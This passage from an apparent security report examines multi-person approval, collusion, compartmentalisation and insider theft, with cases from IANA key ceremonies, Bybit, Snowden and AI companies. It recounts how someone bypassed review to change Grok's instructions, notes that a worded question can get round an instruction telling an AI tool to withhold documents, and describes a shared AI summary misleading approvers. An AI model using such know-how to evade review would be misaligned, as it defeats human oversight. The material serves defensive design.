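The officers then insert their cards one at a time. The PIN adds almost no protection because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card and publishes it. Security therefore depends on who has the cards, and enough officers must stay while the device is active. The participants also check the request before signing it. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), a Verisign representative they know can read out the request's fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone had altered the file. Alternatively, the signing system can confirm that the request follows from the previous one.

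The crypto officers come from outside the organisations that run the system, because IANA excludes anyone affiliated with itself, ICANN or Verisign. Each of the two sites, on the east and west coasts of the United States, has its own seven officers, who come from seven different countries. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them all. A trusted person may hold only one role. Nobody with a role in controlling the root key may have one in controlling Verisign's key, and auditors may not help to control either key.

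Seven more outsiders protect the backup. IANA keeps encrypted copies of the root key and has split the encryption key among these seven by secret sharing, so that any five can rebuild it. This is a stricter threshold than the crypto officers' three. The slower procedure does little harm because recovery should almost never be necessary. The stricter threshold also makes it harder to rebuild the encryption key, which anyone with access to a backup could use to make a working copy of the root key.

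Much of this happens in public view. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs of past ceremonies and to certificates from independent auditors. A key holder explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that outsiders take part to build and maintain public trust in the system.

Unusually, IANA's design also includes an explicit estimate of dishonesty. In its practice statement, IANA assumes that 5% of trusted people are dishonest and aims for a less than one-in-a-million chance that enough of them collaborate. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) has the same figures. The 2022 procedure requires at least two people in each staff role at each site, which is enough information to repeat the calculation.

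| Barrier | People needed | Chance that enough are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Safe room | One of two administrators | 9.75% |
| Safe room | One of two internal witnesses | 9.75% |
| Safe with the signing device | One of two staff with the combination | 9.75% |
| Safe with the smartcards | One of two other staff with the combination | 9.75% |
| Activating the device | Three of seven crypto officers | 0.38% |
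| All of them together | Seven people | 1 in 2.9 million |

The design meets its target at one site, and the chance stays below one in a million across both sites, but the margin is small. If a site had four qualified administrators and four internal witnesses instead of two of each, the figure for that site would rise to about 1.2 in a million. If 10% of trusted people were dishonest, it would be about 1 in 30,000. The 5% is an assumption, and the calculation treats each person as independent, as the five-person example does.

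It also assumes that everyone opens the locks properly. The smartcards stay in IANA's safe between ceremonies, and the officers take home only the keys to their boxes. Four corrupt staff members, one for each of the first four barriers, could in principle drill open three boxes without any officer's help. The chance of finding four such people is about 1 in 11,000. They would leave broken boxes and torn tamper-evident bags, and they would have to deal with the video recording. IANA could then announce an emergency replacement key, which it says it can publish within 48 hours. The policy singles out "undetected theft" as unacceptable, and the ceremony protects against staff with a drill mostly by making the theft obvious.

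Lamb (2010), in *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management*, proposed annual terms for the officers if the first ceremony succeeded, but four of the 21 current key holders have served since 2010. Long service gives an outsider more time to befriend someone whose name and role are public.

### Rules that one person can ignore

Locks enforce most of the ceremony's rules. Many companies have only a written procedure, which works as long as everyone follows it. An incident at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, shows the difference.

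On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI explained the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change required Grok to give a particular answer on a political subject. xAI said that this broke its internal policies and that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process. It promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, to publish the instructions, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

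xAI's rules required at least two people, an author and a reviewer, to change Grok's instructions, but one person seems to have been enough. xAI did not identify the person or explain how they got round the review. Its statement is the only inside account, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an outsider had bribed or persuaded them, though the rule would have failed in either case.

For a system to enforce the rule, the program that puts new instructions into use must block any change that a second person has not approved, and there must be no other way to change the live instructions. Each approval must also apply to one exact version of the text, or an engineer could get a harmless edit approved and then add a line. A company can test the arrangement by asking an engineer to try to make a harmless change alone. The engineer should try every route, including the tools that administrators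 use for repairs, which might let someone switch off the approval check.

Publishing the instructions also lets outsiders notice a bad change and complain, but only after it has taken effect, and only if the published instructions are the ones in use.

### Starting and stopping

The seven-person rule applies to switching on IANA's signing device. Switching it off is much easier, because shutting down the system deactivates the key. Many dangerous processes are also easier to stop than to start. This is sensible because a wrongful start may cause irreversible harm, while a wrongful stop usually causes delay. Also, the first person to see a danger may be the only one who has seen it.

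Suppose five people oversee a risky operation, and each has a 30% chance of independently noticing that something is wrong. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that someone does is 83%. If stopping it requires two people to notice, the chance falls to 47%, and if it requires three, to 16%. In reality someone who notices a problem can try to convince the others, but that takes time and may fail.

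The drawback of letting any one keyholder stop an operation is that a manipulated keyholder can misuse that power. With five keyholders, each with a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one could do so is 9.6%, the same as the chance that at least one could take a dangerous action that needs only a single key. An outsider might persuade that person to halt a security update, or to shut down a service that people depend on during a crisis. A series of false alarms could do more lasting damage if tired colleagues took the power away before it was needed.

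The most serious misuse is to present a dangerous action as a way of stopping something. Silencing the copying alarm and suspending an investigation both stop something, but each removes a protection. A company should therefore judge an action by whether it leaves people safer, whatever it is called. Destroying something also differs from pausing it. Deleting the only copy of the model weights would stop the company from misusing them, but nobody could undo the deletion.

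For the hypothetical company, a reasonable set of rules for five senior staff might be as follows.

| Action | Consent needed |
|---|---|
| Release a new model | Three of five |
| Pause a released model for up to 24 hours | Any one |
| Keep it paused for longer | Two of five |
| Restart it before the pause ends | Three of five |
| Silence the copying alarm | Three of five |
| Delete the last copy of a model's weights | Four of five |

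One manipulated person can pause this company's model for only 24 hours, as long as nobody can renew their own pause. If the danger is real, the person who paused the model has that time to convince one colleague to renew the pause. Restarting early requires approval from as many people as the original release did, because otherwise an outsider could wait for a pause and use a weaker rule to bring the model back. The exact numbers matter less than limiting the harm from one false alarm.

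IANA limits the harm from an interruption by working ahead. It must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the new signatures come into use, so interrupting one would achieve little if the organisers could hold another within the month. A company that runs a live service has no finished work in reserve, so it may need a safe reduced mode to fall back on.

### Delay, emergencies and habit

Each extra approver adds waiting time. Suppose each of five key holders independently has a 50% chance of answering a request within an hour. The chance of getting enough answers in that hour is 97% if the rule requires one, 81% for two, 50% for three and 3% for all five. IANA's policy requires it only to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is soon enough for a signature it needs four times a year. But engineers who have to repair a failing service at night will look for a way round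 a rule that makes them wait, and an outsider can then use the same workaround.

Most organisations therefore allow exceptions in an emergency. IANA's practice statement permits departures from its usual controls after a disaster, provided that management approves them, staff document them and they go no further than the signing work requires. Such a clause may be unavoidable, but it creates another way to cause the harm. If one manager can declare an emergency and then act alone, an outsider who cannot win over three key holders can instead try to convince that manager that there is one. An exception is safer if it still needs two people, covers a single action, expires within hours and triggers a review by someone who did not take part.

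Approval by habit is harder to detect, because the records still show that every change was approved. An engineer who approves thirty routine changes a week may stop reading them. Suppose an author and a reviewer each have an independent 2% chance of being compromised. If the reviewer reads everything and spots every bad change, an outsider needs to compromise both people, and the chance of that is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. If an honest reviewer approves half of all bad changes, a compromised author will often succeed alone. The chance that a bad change gets through then rises to about 1%, compared with 2% if there were no reviewer.

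Adding a third reviewer may not help much, since each can assume that the others have read the change. It is better to ask for fewer approvals, and only for actions that could do serious harm. A company can also test its reviewers' attention by occasionally submitting bad changes on purpose, as the hospital did with fake phishing emails, and counting how many they reject. The test needs a safeguard that keeps these changes from taking effect if reviewers approve them.

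## When the approvers are not independent of one another

The figures for five key holders assume that compromising one person leaves the other four as trustworthy as before. If each has a 2% chance of being compromised and nothing links them, the chance that an outsider can gather three keys is only 0.0078%. But people who hold keys for the same company usually share a manager, an email system and a canteen, which can link their risks.

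Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of a common cause that compromises all five at once, such as a forged instruction that everyone believes. The chance that at least three are compromised becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000078 ≈ 0.0051,

or about 0.51%, some 65 times the earlier figure. Requiring more keys no longer helps much.

| Keys needed | Risk with no common cause | Risk with a 0.5% common cause |
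|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.88% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.0078% | 0.51% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.50% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 310 million | 0.50% |

Engineers who assess nuclear plants met the same problem with backup pumps and generators, which one flood or one maintenance error can disable together. In the 1970s, the engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of failures comes from causes that disable every similar component together and that the rest affect one component alone. If each component has a chance p of failing, the chance of losing all of them under the model is at least β × p, however many backups the plant has.

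The model can be applied to the key holders with each person's total risk still at 2%. If β is 10%, that 2% consists of 0.2% from a shared cause and 1.8% from separate ones. The risk under the three-key rule is then 0.21%, about 26 times the figure for independent holders.

Some shared causes give each person a separate chance to resist. Engineers also have a model for this, the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock reaches every component and each one independently survives or fails. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone sends all five key holders a convincing forgery, and each has a 50% chance of believing it. At least three will believe it half the time, so the forgery adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk under a three-key rule. Requiring more keys helps here, since all five holders would believe the forgery only once in 32 times. Training that lowers each person's chance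 of believing it to 20% would cut the added risk under the three-key rule to 0.06 percentage points.

A designer therefore needs to know whether the approvers judge a request separately or all rely on one judgement. For pumps, engineers can estimate β by counting how many failed together. Nobody has comparable records for key holders, so the 0.5% and the 10% are only illustrations.

### Colleagues who collude

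An outsider who has compromised one approver may not have to approach the next, because the first approver can. A colleague knows who is in debt, who is angry with the company and who never reads what they sign. If an engineer has a 2% chance of being compromised, and a compromised engineer has a 50% chance of bringing in the reviewer she needs, the risk from that route is 1%. If the two could only be compromised independently, each with a 2% chance, the risk would be 0.04%.

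There is some evidence that collusion is common in workplace fraud. Around half the cases in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 report, which were submitted by the investigators who worked on them, involved more than one culprit. The median loss was about $75,000 for a lone culprit, $135,000 for two and $329,000 for three or more. Collusion may cause larger losses by defeating checks that would have stopped one person, but large sums may also have more checks, so that stealing them requires help. The report covers only frauds that were discovered.

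Experiments can separate these explanations better. Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to handle a piece of business. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schickora (2011) tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the gift then chose whether to return a favour, which cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell on other participants in some sessions and on a donation to Doctors without Borders in others. The same players stayed together for ten rounds.

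Some officials decided alone, and others decided in pairs. When a pair disagreed, each saw the other's choice and both chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. Any disagreement left after that counted as a refusal, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

Officials who decided alone completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each member received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If the members of a pair had decided independently, each agreeing as often as a lone official, both would have agreed about 6% of the time.

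The veto failed because people who first refused the favour later agreed to it. Among pairs that began by disagreeing, 73% ended with a corrupt deal when each received the full bribe, and 53% when they split it. If the first refusal had been final, pairs overall would have been corrupt 24% and 22% of the time, about as often as a single official. Of the 132 statements Schickora sorted from the pairs' messages, more than half argued for keeping the briber's money coming. About one in eight mentioned the harm to others, and an argument about profit usually followed.

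The game differs from a theft of model weights in ways that probably exaggerate the problem. An official could keep the bribe and do nothing in return, so corruption required some patience, and pairs may have been better than individuals at seeing that a favour now would bring another bribe later. A thief who wants one copy of a file offers no later bribes. The players also risked no punishment and earned about €14 on average. The effect of a second person may also depend on which side of the deal they are on. In another experiment, requiring two people on the briber's side to agree did not change bribes in a single round but reduced them when the game was repeated.

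*The collaborative roots of corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015) reports an experiment in Germany that involved no briber. Player A rolled a die in private and typed in the result. Player B saw A's number, rolled another die in private and typed in that result. If the two numbers matched, each player received that many euros, and otherwise neither received anything. Each pair did this 20 times. The roles resemble those of an author and a reviewer, because A can inflate a claim but it earns money only if B reports the same number.

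Honest players would have reported a match 16.7% of the time. The 20 pairs reported one 81.5% of the time, while people who rolled both dice themselves reported one 55% of the time. Partners also tended to be dishonest together. Five of the A players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match in every round. Among the other 15 pairs, only five B players reported a match in every round. Another experiment in Britain produced very similar rates of cheating, and doubling the payments made no difference.

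Cheating fell when the reviewer had nothing to gain. When B received a fixed €1 per round, the pairs reported matches about 42% of the time, half the rate for pairs who shared the reward. That was still well above the honest rate, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit.

These players could not be caught, and their cheating cost only the experimenters money. That matters because *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), which pooled results from 10,923 participants, found less joint cheating in field studies than in laboratories, less when it harmed third parties, and more when the financial incentives were high. An engineer asked to help steal a dangerous model would know that it could hurt people and that she might go to prison, but the money on offer might be thousands of times greater. The experiments therefore can't tell us how likely she is to agree,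 but they give a reason to doubt that a second person acts as an independent check, particularly if both people gain from going ahead.

### Approvers who rely on one another

Two honest approvers can also fail together. If a director asks two of her subordinates to approve a request, they may sign because they trust her or because she decides their pay. An outsider who has deceived the director may then get all three signatures without deceiving anyone else. The clerks at Barings were in a similar position when Leeson told them what to record.

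Trust between equals has the same effect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a "halo effect", in which managers assume that employees they like are trustworthy. A reviewer who has worked happily beside an author for five years is likely to read her changes less closely than a stranger's.

Even when neither rank nor friendship connects two approvers, each may rely on the other's check. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two American fighter pilots who were supposed to confirm the identity of two helicopters independently. The second pilot could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The helicopters were American, and the pilots shot them down over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all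 26 people on board.

More checkers can make this worse. In 2004 NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. If 100 reviewers each had even a 5% chance of noticing the fault, independently of one another, the chance that all of them would miss it was 0.6%. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, guesses that the reviewers missed it partly because there were so many of them, since people check less carefully when they know that others check before and after them. The reviewers may instead have relied on the same drawings, or few of them may have looked at the switches at all. Either would also mean that the project had far fewer than 100 independent checks.

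### The same screen, adviser or workplace

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a digital wallet that required several people to approve any transfer, and they approved this one. They used a web page from an outside supplier to see what they were signing. The thieves had broken into the computer of one of the supplier's developers and altered the page, so it showed a routine transfer while the approvers' signatures handed the thieves control of the wallet.

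One false display compromised all the approvers, in the sense used here, so nobody had to bribe or deceive them one at a time. Thirty approvers looking at the same page would have been little safer than three. The smallest sufficient group was in practice one person, rather than the number of signatures Bybit required, because anyone able to change that page could mislead all the signers. Their signing devices provided a separate view, but it showed the transaction as code that was hard for a person to interpret.

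An AI adviser can have the same effect as the web page. If five busy approvers ask the same system to summarise a long request and read only the summary, they will all miss any dangerous detail it leaves out, whether through tampering or by mistake. If this happens in one dangerous request out of 200, the approvers will miss the danger at least 0.5% of the time, the rate given for the common cause in the first table. Discussing the request may not reveal the omission, because they have all read only the same summary. The same problem arises if an AI system gives one approval and a person who consults that system gives the other.

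A shared workplace can also affect people who were vetted individually. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a regular test on launch procedures, some by text message. These officers work under a two-person rule. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use. The Air Force soon suspended 92 of about 190 launch officers at the base, some for cheating and others because they might have known about it and not reported it.

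If each officer had independently had a 2% chance of taking part in the cheating, about four would have done so. The cause affected the whole base. Although the pass mark was 90%, commanders treated anything below a perfect score as a failure and used the scores to decide promotions. The cheating didn't bring anyone closer to launching a missile, and helping a friend in an exam is much less serious than helping an enemy. But the two-person rule assumes that an officer will resist or report a partner who breaks the rules, and many officers at Malmstrom had got used to going along with cheating and not reporting it.

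### Sagan's argument about guards

Adding people might make an organisation less secure if they bring extra ways to fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could happen at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and experts had called for more guards at American nuclear power plants and weapons facilities. Sagan thought this policy was tempting because it was simple. He did not claim that more guards would always be harmful, but he gave three ways adding them could backfire.

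He compared the first to adding engines to an aircraft. A spare engine keeps the aircraft flying if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each new guard is one more person who might help the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of working for them, a force of five has a 5% chance of containing at least one such insider, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

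Sagan's second mechanism was shirking, in which each guard makes less effort because others are on duty. The third was overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take more risks, much as drivers may go faster when they wear seat belts.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but objected that nobody had published data on how strongly. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack and each additional guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed how much the result depends on that assumption by having each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

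| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. Under the mildest assumption, adding guards keeps improving security. Bunn thought it implausible that the benefit would fall to zero, since many facilities around the world employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently think it worthwhile.

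He also gave reasons why a larger force might make each guard more effective. Some American guards had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay if they expected to win. One traitor is a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among 20. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks, and a small one may not. But he warned that a site that hires quickly may check backgrounds less thoroughly, which would give the new guards a shared weakness.

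A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* partly supports Sagan. It modelled a country that keeps hiring guards until people feel safe. Security improved at first, then declined as attackers infiltrated the growing force. Shirking made the decline worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause one. The result depends on the assumption that the authorities' capacity to supervise guards stays the same as the number of guards rises, and the simulation provides no evidence for that assumption.

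The argument about insiders applies only partly to multi-person approval. A guard with a key can let attackers in alone, so each new guard may give them another way in. A new approver whose consent is compulsory is one more person the outsider has to win over. Enlarging the pool of approvers while keeping the threshold the same is closer to hiring guards. If each key holder poses an independent 2% risk, the risk under a three-key rule rises from 0.0078% with five holders to 0.086% with ten. Approvers, like guards, may also shirk.

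### Making approvers more independent

Reducing the chance of a common cause usually lowers the risk more than adding signatures does. In the five-person example, raising the threshold from three keys to five lowers the risk only from 0.51% to 0.50%, while halving the chance of the common cause lowers it to 0.26%.

Choosing approvers from different teams with different managers mainly reduces deference. At least one approver should neither depend on the requester for pay or promotion nor gain from the request's success. In Weisel and Shalvi's experiment, pairs reported about half as many matches when the second player's pay was fixed. This suggests that a company should not give the reviewer of a model release a bonus for meeting the release date.

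Approvers chosen for their independence tend to know less about what they are approving. In the hypothetical company of forty, only six engineers understand the storage system. A lawyer who has to approve a copy of the weights may belong to a different team and report to a different manager, but if she can't tell a backup from a theft, she will ask a storage engineer and sign what he recommends. It would be better to give her a check she can do herself, such as phoning the supposed recipient on a number the company already has on file.

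Separate tools and sources of information protect against a false display. One approver could read the request on the usual system, and another on a device with different software from a different supplier. The second device has to show the request in a form that people understand, which Bybit's arrangement did not do. Two AI advisers are better than one for the same reason, though they may make the same mistake if both read the same misleading document. An approver who goes back to the original evidence avoids that problem but loses the time that the summary was meant to save.

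Random pairing makes collusion harder. Suppose two of the ten product engineers are working together to change the deployed model's instructions. If the author can choose her reviewer, she will choose her accomplice, but if the system picks one of the other nine at random, she has a one in nine chance of getting him. If she can withdraw the change and resubmit it, her chance of getting him at least once in six attempts rises to 51%. The system should therefore keep the same reviewer for the same change and report repeated withdrawals. Changing partners also leaves less time for corrupt relationships to form. In a 2004 bribery experiment, the economist Klaus Abbink found that bribes were lower when bribers met a new official each round than when they kept the same one. Random pairing doesn't help when the display that reviewers rely on is false, because every possible pair sees the same display.

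A company could also have each approver record a decision privately before any discussion, because Schickora's pairs had a veto but talked each other out of using it. A refusal should then go to someone outside the pair, not back to the colleague who wants to proceed. Discussion has value, since an honest approver may have misunderstood the request, but an outsider can exploit it. Leib, writing in *Scientific American*, suggests forgiving people who report a deception they took part in, so that colluders would have to worry that a partner might come forward first. She also recommends responding early to small acts of dishonesty because they spread within groups, as the exam answers did at Malmstrom.

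A company can measure how independent its approvers are by submitting harmless requests that they ought to reject. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 20% of them. If the approvers were independent, a pair would both accept about 4%. If they both accept 15% in the test, the second approver stops only a quarter of the bad requests that get past the first. Some of that overlap will come from requests that an outsider would also accept, because they are hard for anyone to recognise as bad. Bunn proposed a similar test for nuclear guards, which would use the mock attacks that American facilities already staged with harmless weapons to find out how the size of a guard force affects its performance. Such tests can reveal careless habits and shared blind spots, but not whether two approvers would agree to a real bribe.

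## Limiting what each person can see and reach

Approval rules can hold up a payment or a release, but they can't stop a compromised employee from repeating what she already knows. An organisation can limit how much she knows and which systems she can damage. Least privilege sets these limits for each person, and compartmentalisation sets them across the whole organisation.

A company can grant different kinds of access separately. An engineer might be able to read a file but not change it, or change it but not delete the backup. Access can also expire. Suppose that on four days a year a storage engineer repairs the system that holds the model weights. If her access is permanent, an outsider who steals her password can use it on any day. If her access opens for each repair and closes that evening, the password works on about 1% of days. Expiring access helps much less against an outsider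 who has won her over, because she can wait for the next repair.

Taking away access limits what people can do more effectively than what they know. An engineer who loses the right to delete files can no longer delete them, but if she loses the right to read them, she still remembers what she read and has any copies she made. Someone who moves to a new compartment every year for five years knows the secrets of all five, even if the company closes each old account on time.

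### A hundred projects in ten compartments

Suppose a company has 100 employees and 100 secret projects of equal value. Each employee has a 1% chance of being compromised over several years, independently of the others, and a compromised employee discloses everything within reach. If m people can reach a project, the chance that it leaks is

1 − 0.99^m.

If everyone can reach everything, m is 100 and the chance of a leak is 63%. The projects all leak together, so the company loses either none of them or all 100. Its expected loss, the average over many such companies, is 63 projects.

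If the company instead forms ten compartments, each with ten projects and ten people, only ten people can reach any given project. Each project's chance of leaking falls to 9.6%, and the expected loss falls to 9.6 projects. If one person is compromised, the company loses ten projects. It loses all 100 only if someone in every compartment is compromised, and the chance of that is about 1 in 16 billion.

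The chance that at least one employee is compromised is still 63%. Compartments leave the number of leaks unchanged and make each one smaller.

In practice, some people need to work across compartments. The table shows what happens if every employee belongs to two or three compartments, or if ten of the 100 employees are administrators who can reach everything. The last column gives the smallest group that could disclose all 100 projects.

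| Arrangement | People who can reach each project | Expected loss (projects) | Most that one person can disclose | Smallest group that can disclose everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | 100 | 63 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten separate compartments | 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone belongs to two | 20 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| Everyone belongs to three | 30 | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| Ten administrators reach all ten | 19 | 17 | 100 | 1 |

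Adding ten administrators raises the expected loss about as much as giving everyone a second compartment. But any one of them can disclose everything, so the chance of losing all 100 projects rises from 1 in 16 billion to nearly 10%. A capable outsider would also focus on the administrators. If that raises each one's chance of being compromised to 10%, the expected loss is 68 projects, and the compartments achieve very little.

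A company checking its own arrangements needs to count both how many people can reach each secret and how many secrets each person can reach. A review that looks at one project at a time will produce only the first count.

### Snowden and the administrators

Edward Snowden worked as a systems administrator for the contractor Dell at a site of the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, then moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in 2013. The access that administrators had to keep the NSA's network running also let them open files unrelated to their own work. In a 2016 review, the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives concluded that Snowden had used this access to search colleagues' personal network drives, and had removed about 1.5 million documents. His supporters dispute that number and much else in the review.

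Even as an administrator, Snowden could not open everything at the NSA. According to a memo that the agency sent to Congress in February 2014, he got around this limit with the help of a civilian colleague, who let Snowden use his digital certificate and typed his password at Snowden's computer, where Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers.

Designers can set up a system so that administrators can run it without being able to read what it holds. If users encrypt their files and the administrators have no key, an administrator can move, back up or delete a file but cannot read it. This protection is incomplete, because an administrator who can install software on a colleague's computer may be able to copy a file when the colleague opens it.

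The NSA tried several remedies at once. Its director, Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for administrators. That August he said it planned to cut the number of administrators, then about 1,000, by around 90%, mostly through automation. The agency also began 40 security projects under the name Secure the Net.

In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general examined seven NSA projects concerned with privileged access. The NSA had introduced two-person controls at its data centres and machine rooms, but staff did not consistently lock the server racks inside. Administrators had to pass a second login check, but some other high-risk users did not have to. The agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorised to transfer data, and it had not fully installed the technology to monitor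 privileged users. That year, FBI agents arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking classified material home for about two decades.

Even with a large budget, a recent disaster and Congress watching, the agency struggled to take access away from people who already had it. It had managed to add a second person at the door, which adds a little work for everyone. Removing access is harder because the people who have it can usually name a task that would suffer, while it is difficult to point to a leak that the removal would prevent.

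### What engineers at AI companies could reach

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. When the US Department of Justice charged him in 2024, it alleged that he had taken more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for companies based in China.

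According to the indictment, Ding wrote software for the processors in Google's AI data centres, so Google gave him access to confidential material about the hardware, the software that managed it and the models that ran on it. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Narrower access might have reduced what he took, but much of it concerned the kind of system he worked on. His lawyers argued at trial that the files could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected that argument, but if thousands of people could open the files, m was very large.

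OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tried to limit how many employees know about each project. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, from July 2025, describes a system of "information tenting", in which only staff formally admitted to a project may see or discuss it. OpenAI developed its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, in isolated environments with no internet connection. The system reportedly frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

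A Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026 suggests that OpenAI limited access to its code less than it limited what staff could discuss. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it kept most of its code in a single shared store, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. The company and one of the five people also said that it had restricted access to sensitive work.

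Both accounts may be accurate, since they differ mainly over how much an engineer could learn from the shared store. A company can limit discussion of a project to thirty people while several hundred others can read the code that implements it. An audit of the tents would list only those thirty and miss everyone else with access to the code.

The size of the store used to give it some protection. It was dense and complicated, which may have put off some would-be thieves, but AI agents can now search that much material. Someone who read one file a minute throughout every working day would need more than eight years to get through a million files, but a few hundred AI agents working in parallel could do it in days. If a company had relied on nobody having the time to look, its staff could now find far more than before with the same permissions.

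Outsiders can also exploit broad access without persuading an insider to help. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Through these accounts they reached some internal systems, including the shared code store, and they reported what they had found to OpenAI. In 2023 an intruder took details about the GPT-4 model despite reaching only messaging channels open to the whole company, according to OpenAI.

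### Search tools that join up scattered facts

Compartments also fail if people can assemble a secret from pieces that are not secret. A room calendar shows when a meeting is, a staff directory shows which building an executive works in, and a travel request shows that she will visit a certain country next month. Most companies let any employee see at least some of this. Anyone who put it together could work out where and when a confidential conversation would happen, but until recently they had to know where to look. An AI search tool that covers the company's documents can give them the answer directly.

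In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Staff had found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). These are allegations, and he has not been convicted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), his lawyer has said that he will contest them and that the charge concerns recording, not acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said publicly that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. In November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI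 Case* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that he asked a workplace "productivity tool" a series of questions before installing the device. The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder* lists the topics as building addresses, meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars, the whereabouts of senior leaders, and meetings with outside partners. According to a court filing that NDTV describes, he also used an employee AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

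All of this could have happened with the tool working normally. A new employee looking for a meeting room might ask some of the same questions. If the allegations are true, an engineer who was not authorised to enter the room could still use ordinary office software to choose it as a target.

An AI tool that answers questions from an organisation's documents has to read a great many of them to be useful. If it answers everyone from everything it has read, each user in effect has the tool's access as well as their own. Designers can prevent this by having the system check the user's permissions before it retrieves a document. Instructing the AI model to withhold certain documents is weaker, because a cleverly worded question may get round the instruction.

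The second problem arises when a user is allowed to read every document but the combination is sensitive, and permission checks do not solve it. The company can reduce the information it gives the tool, for example by having executives' calendars show only that they are busy. It can also require users to give a reason when they ask where a particular person will be. Each restriction makes the tool a little less useful to the many employees with ordinary requests, such as booking a room.

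### Why ideas are harder to contain than weights

Even a company that keeps its weights on a few closely guarded servers has to let its researchers talk about their work. According to RAND's study of algorithmic insights, how easily a technique leaks depends on how complicated it is, how many people need it for their work, where they keep it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is difficult to steal from memory. But experts at RAND's workshop thought the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call, despite its enormous value.

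Useful ideas are also often needed in more than one compartment. If all ten compartments in the earlier example need the same training technique, 100 people know it, and its chance of leaking is 63% however the company divides them.

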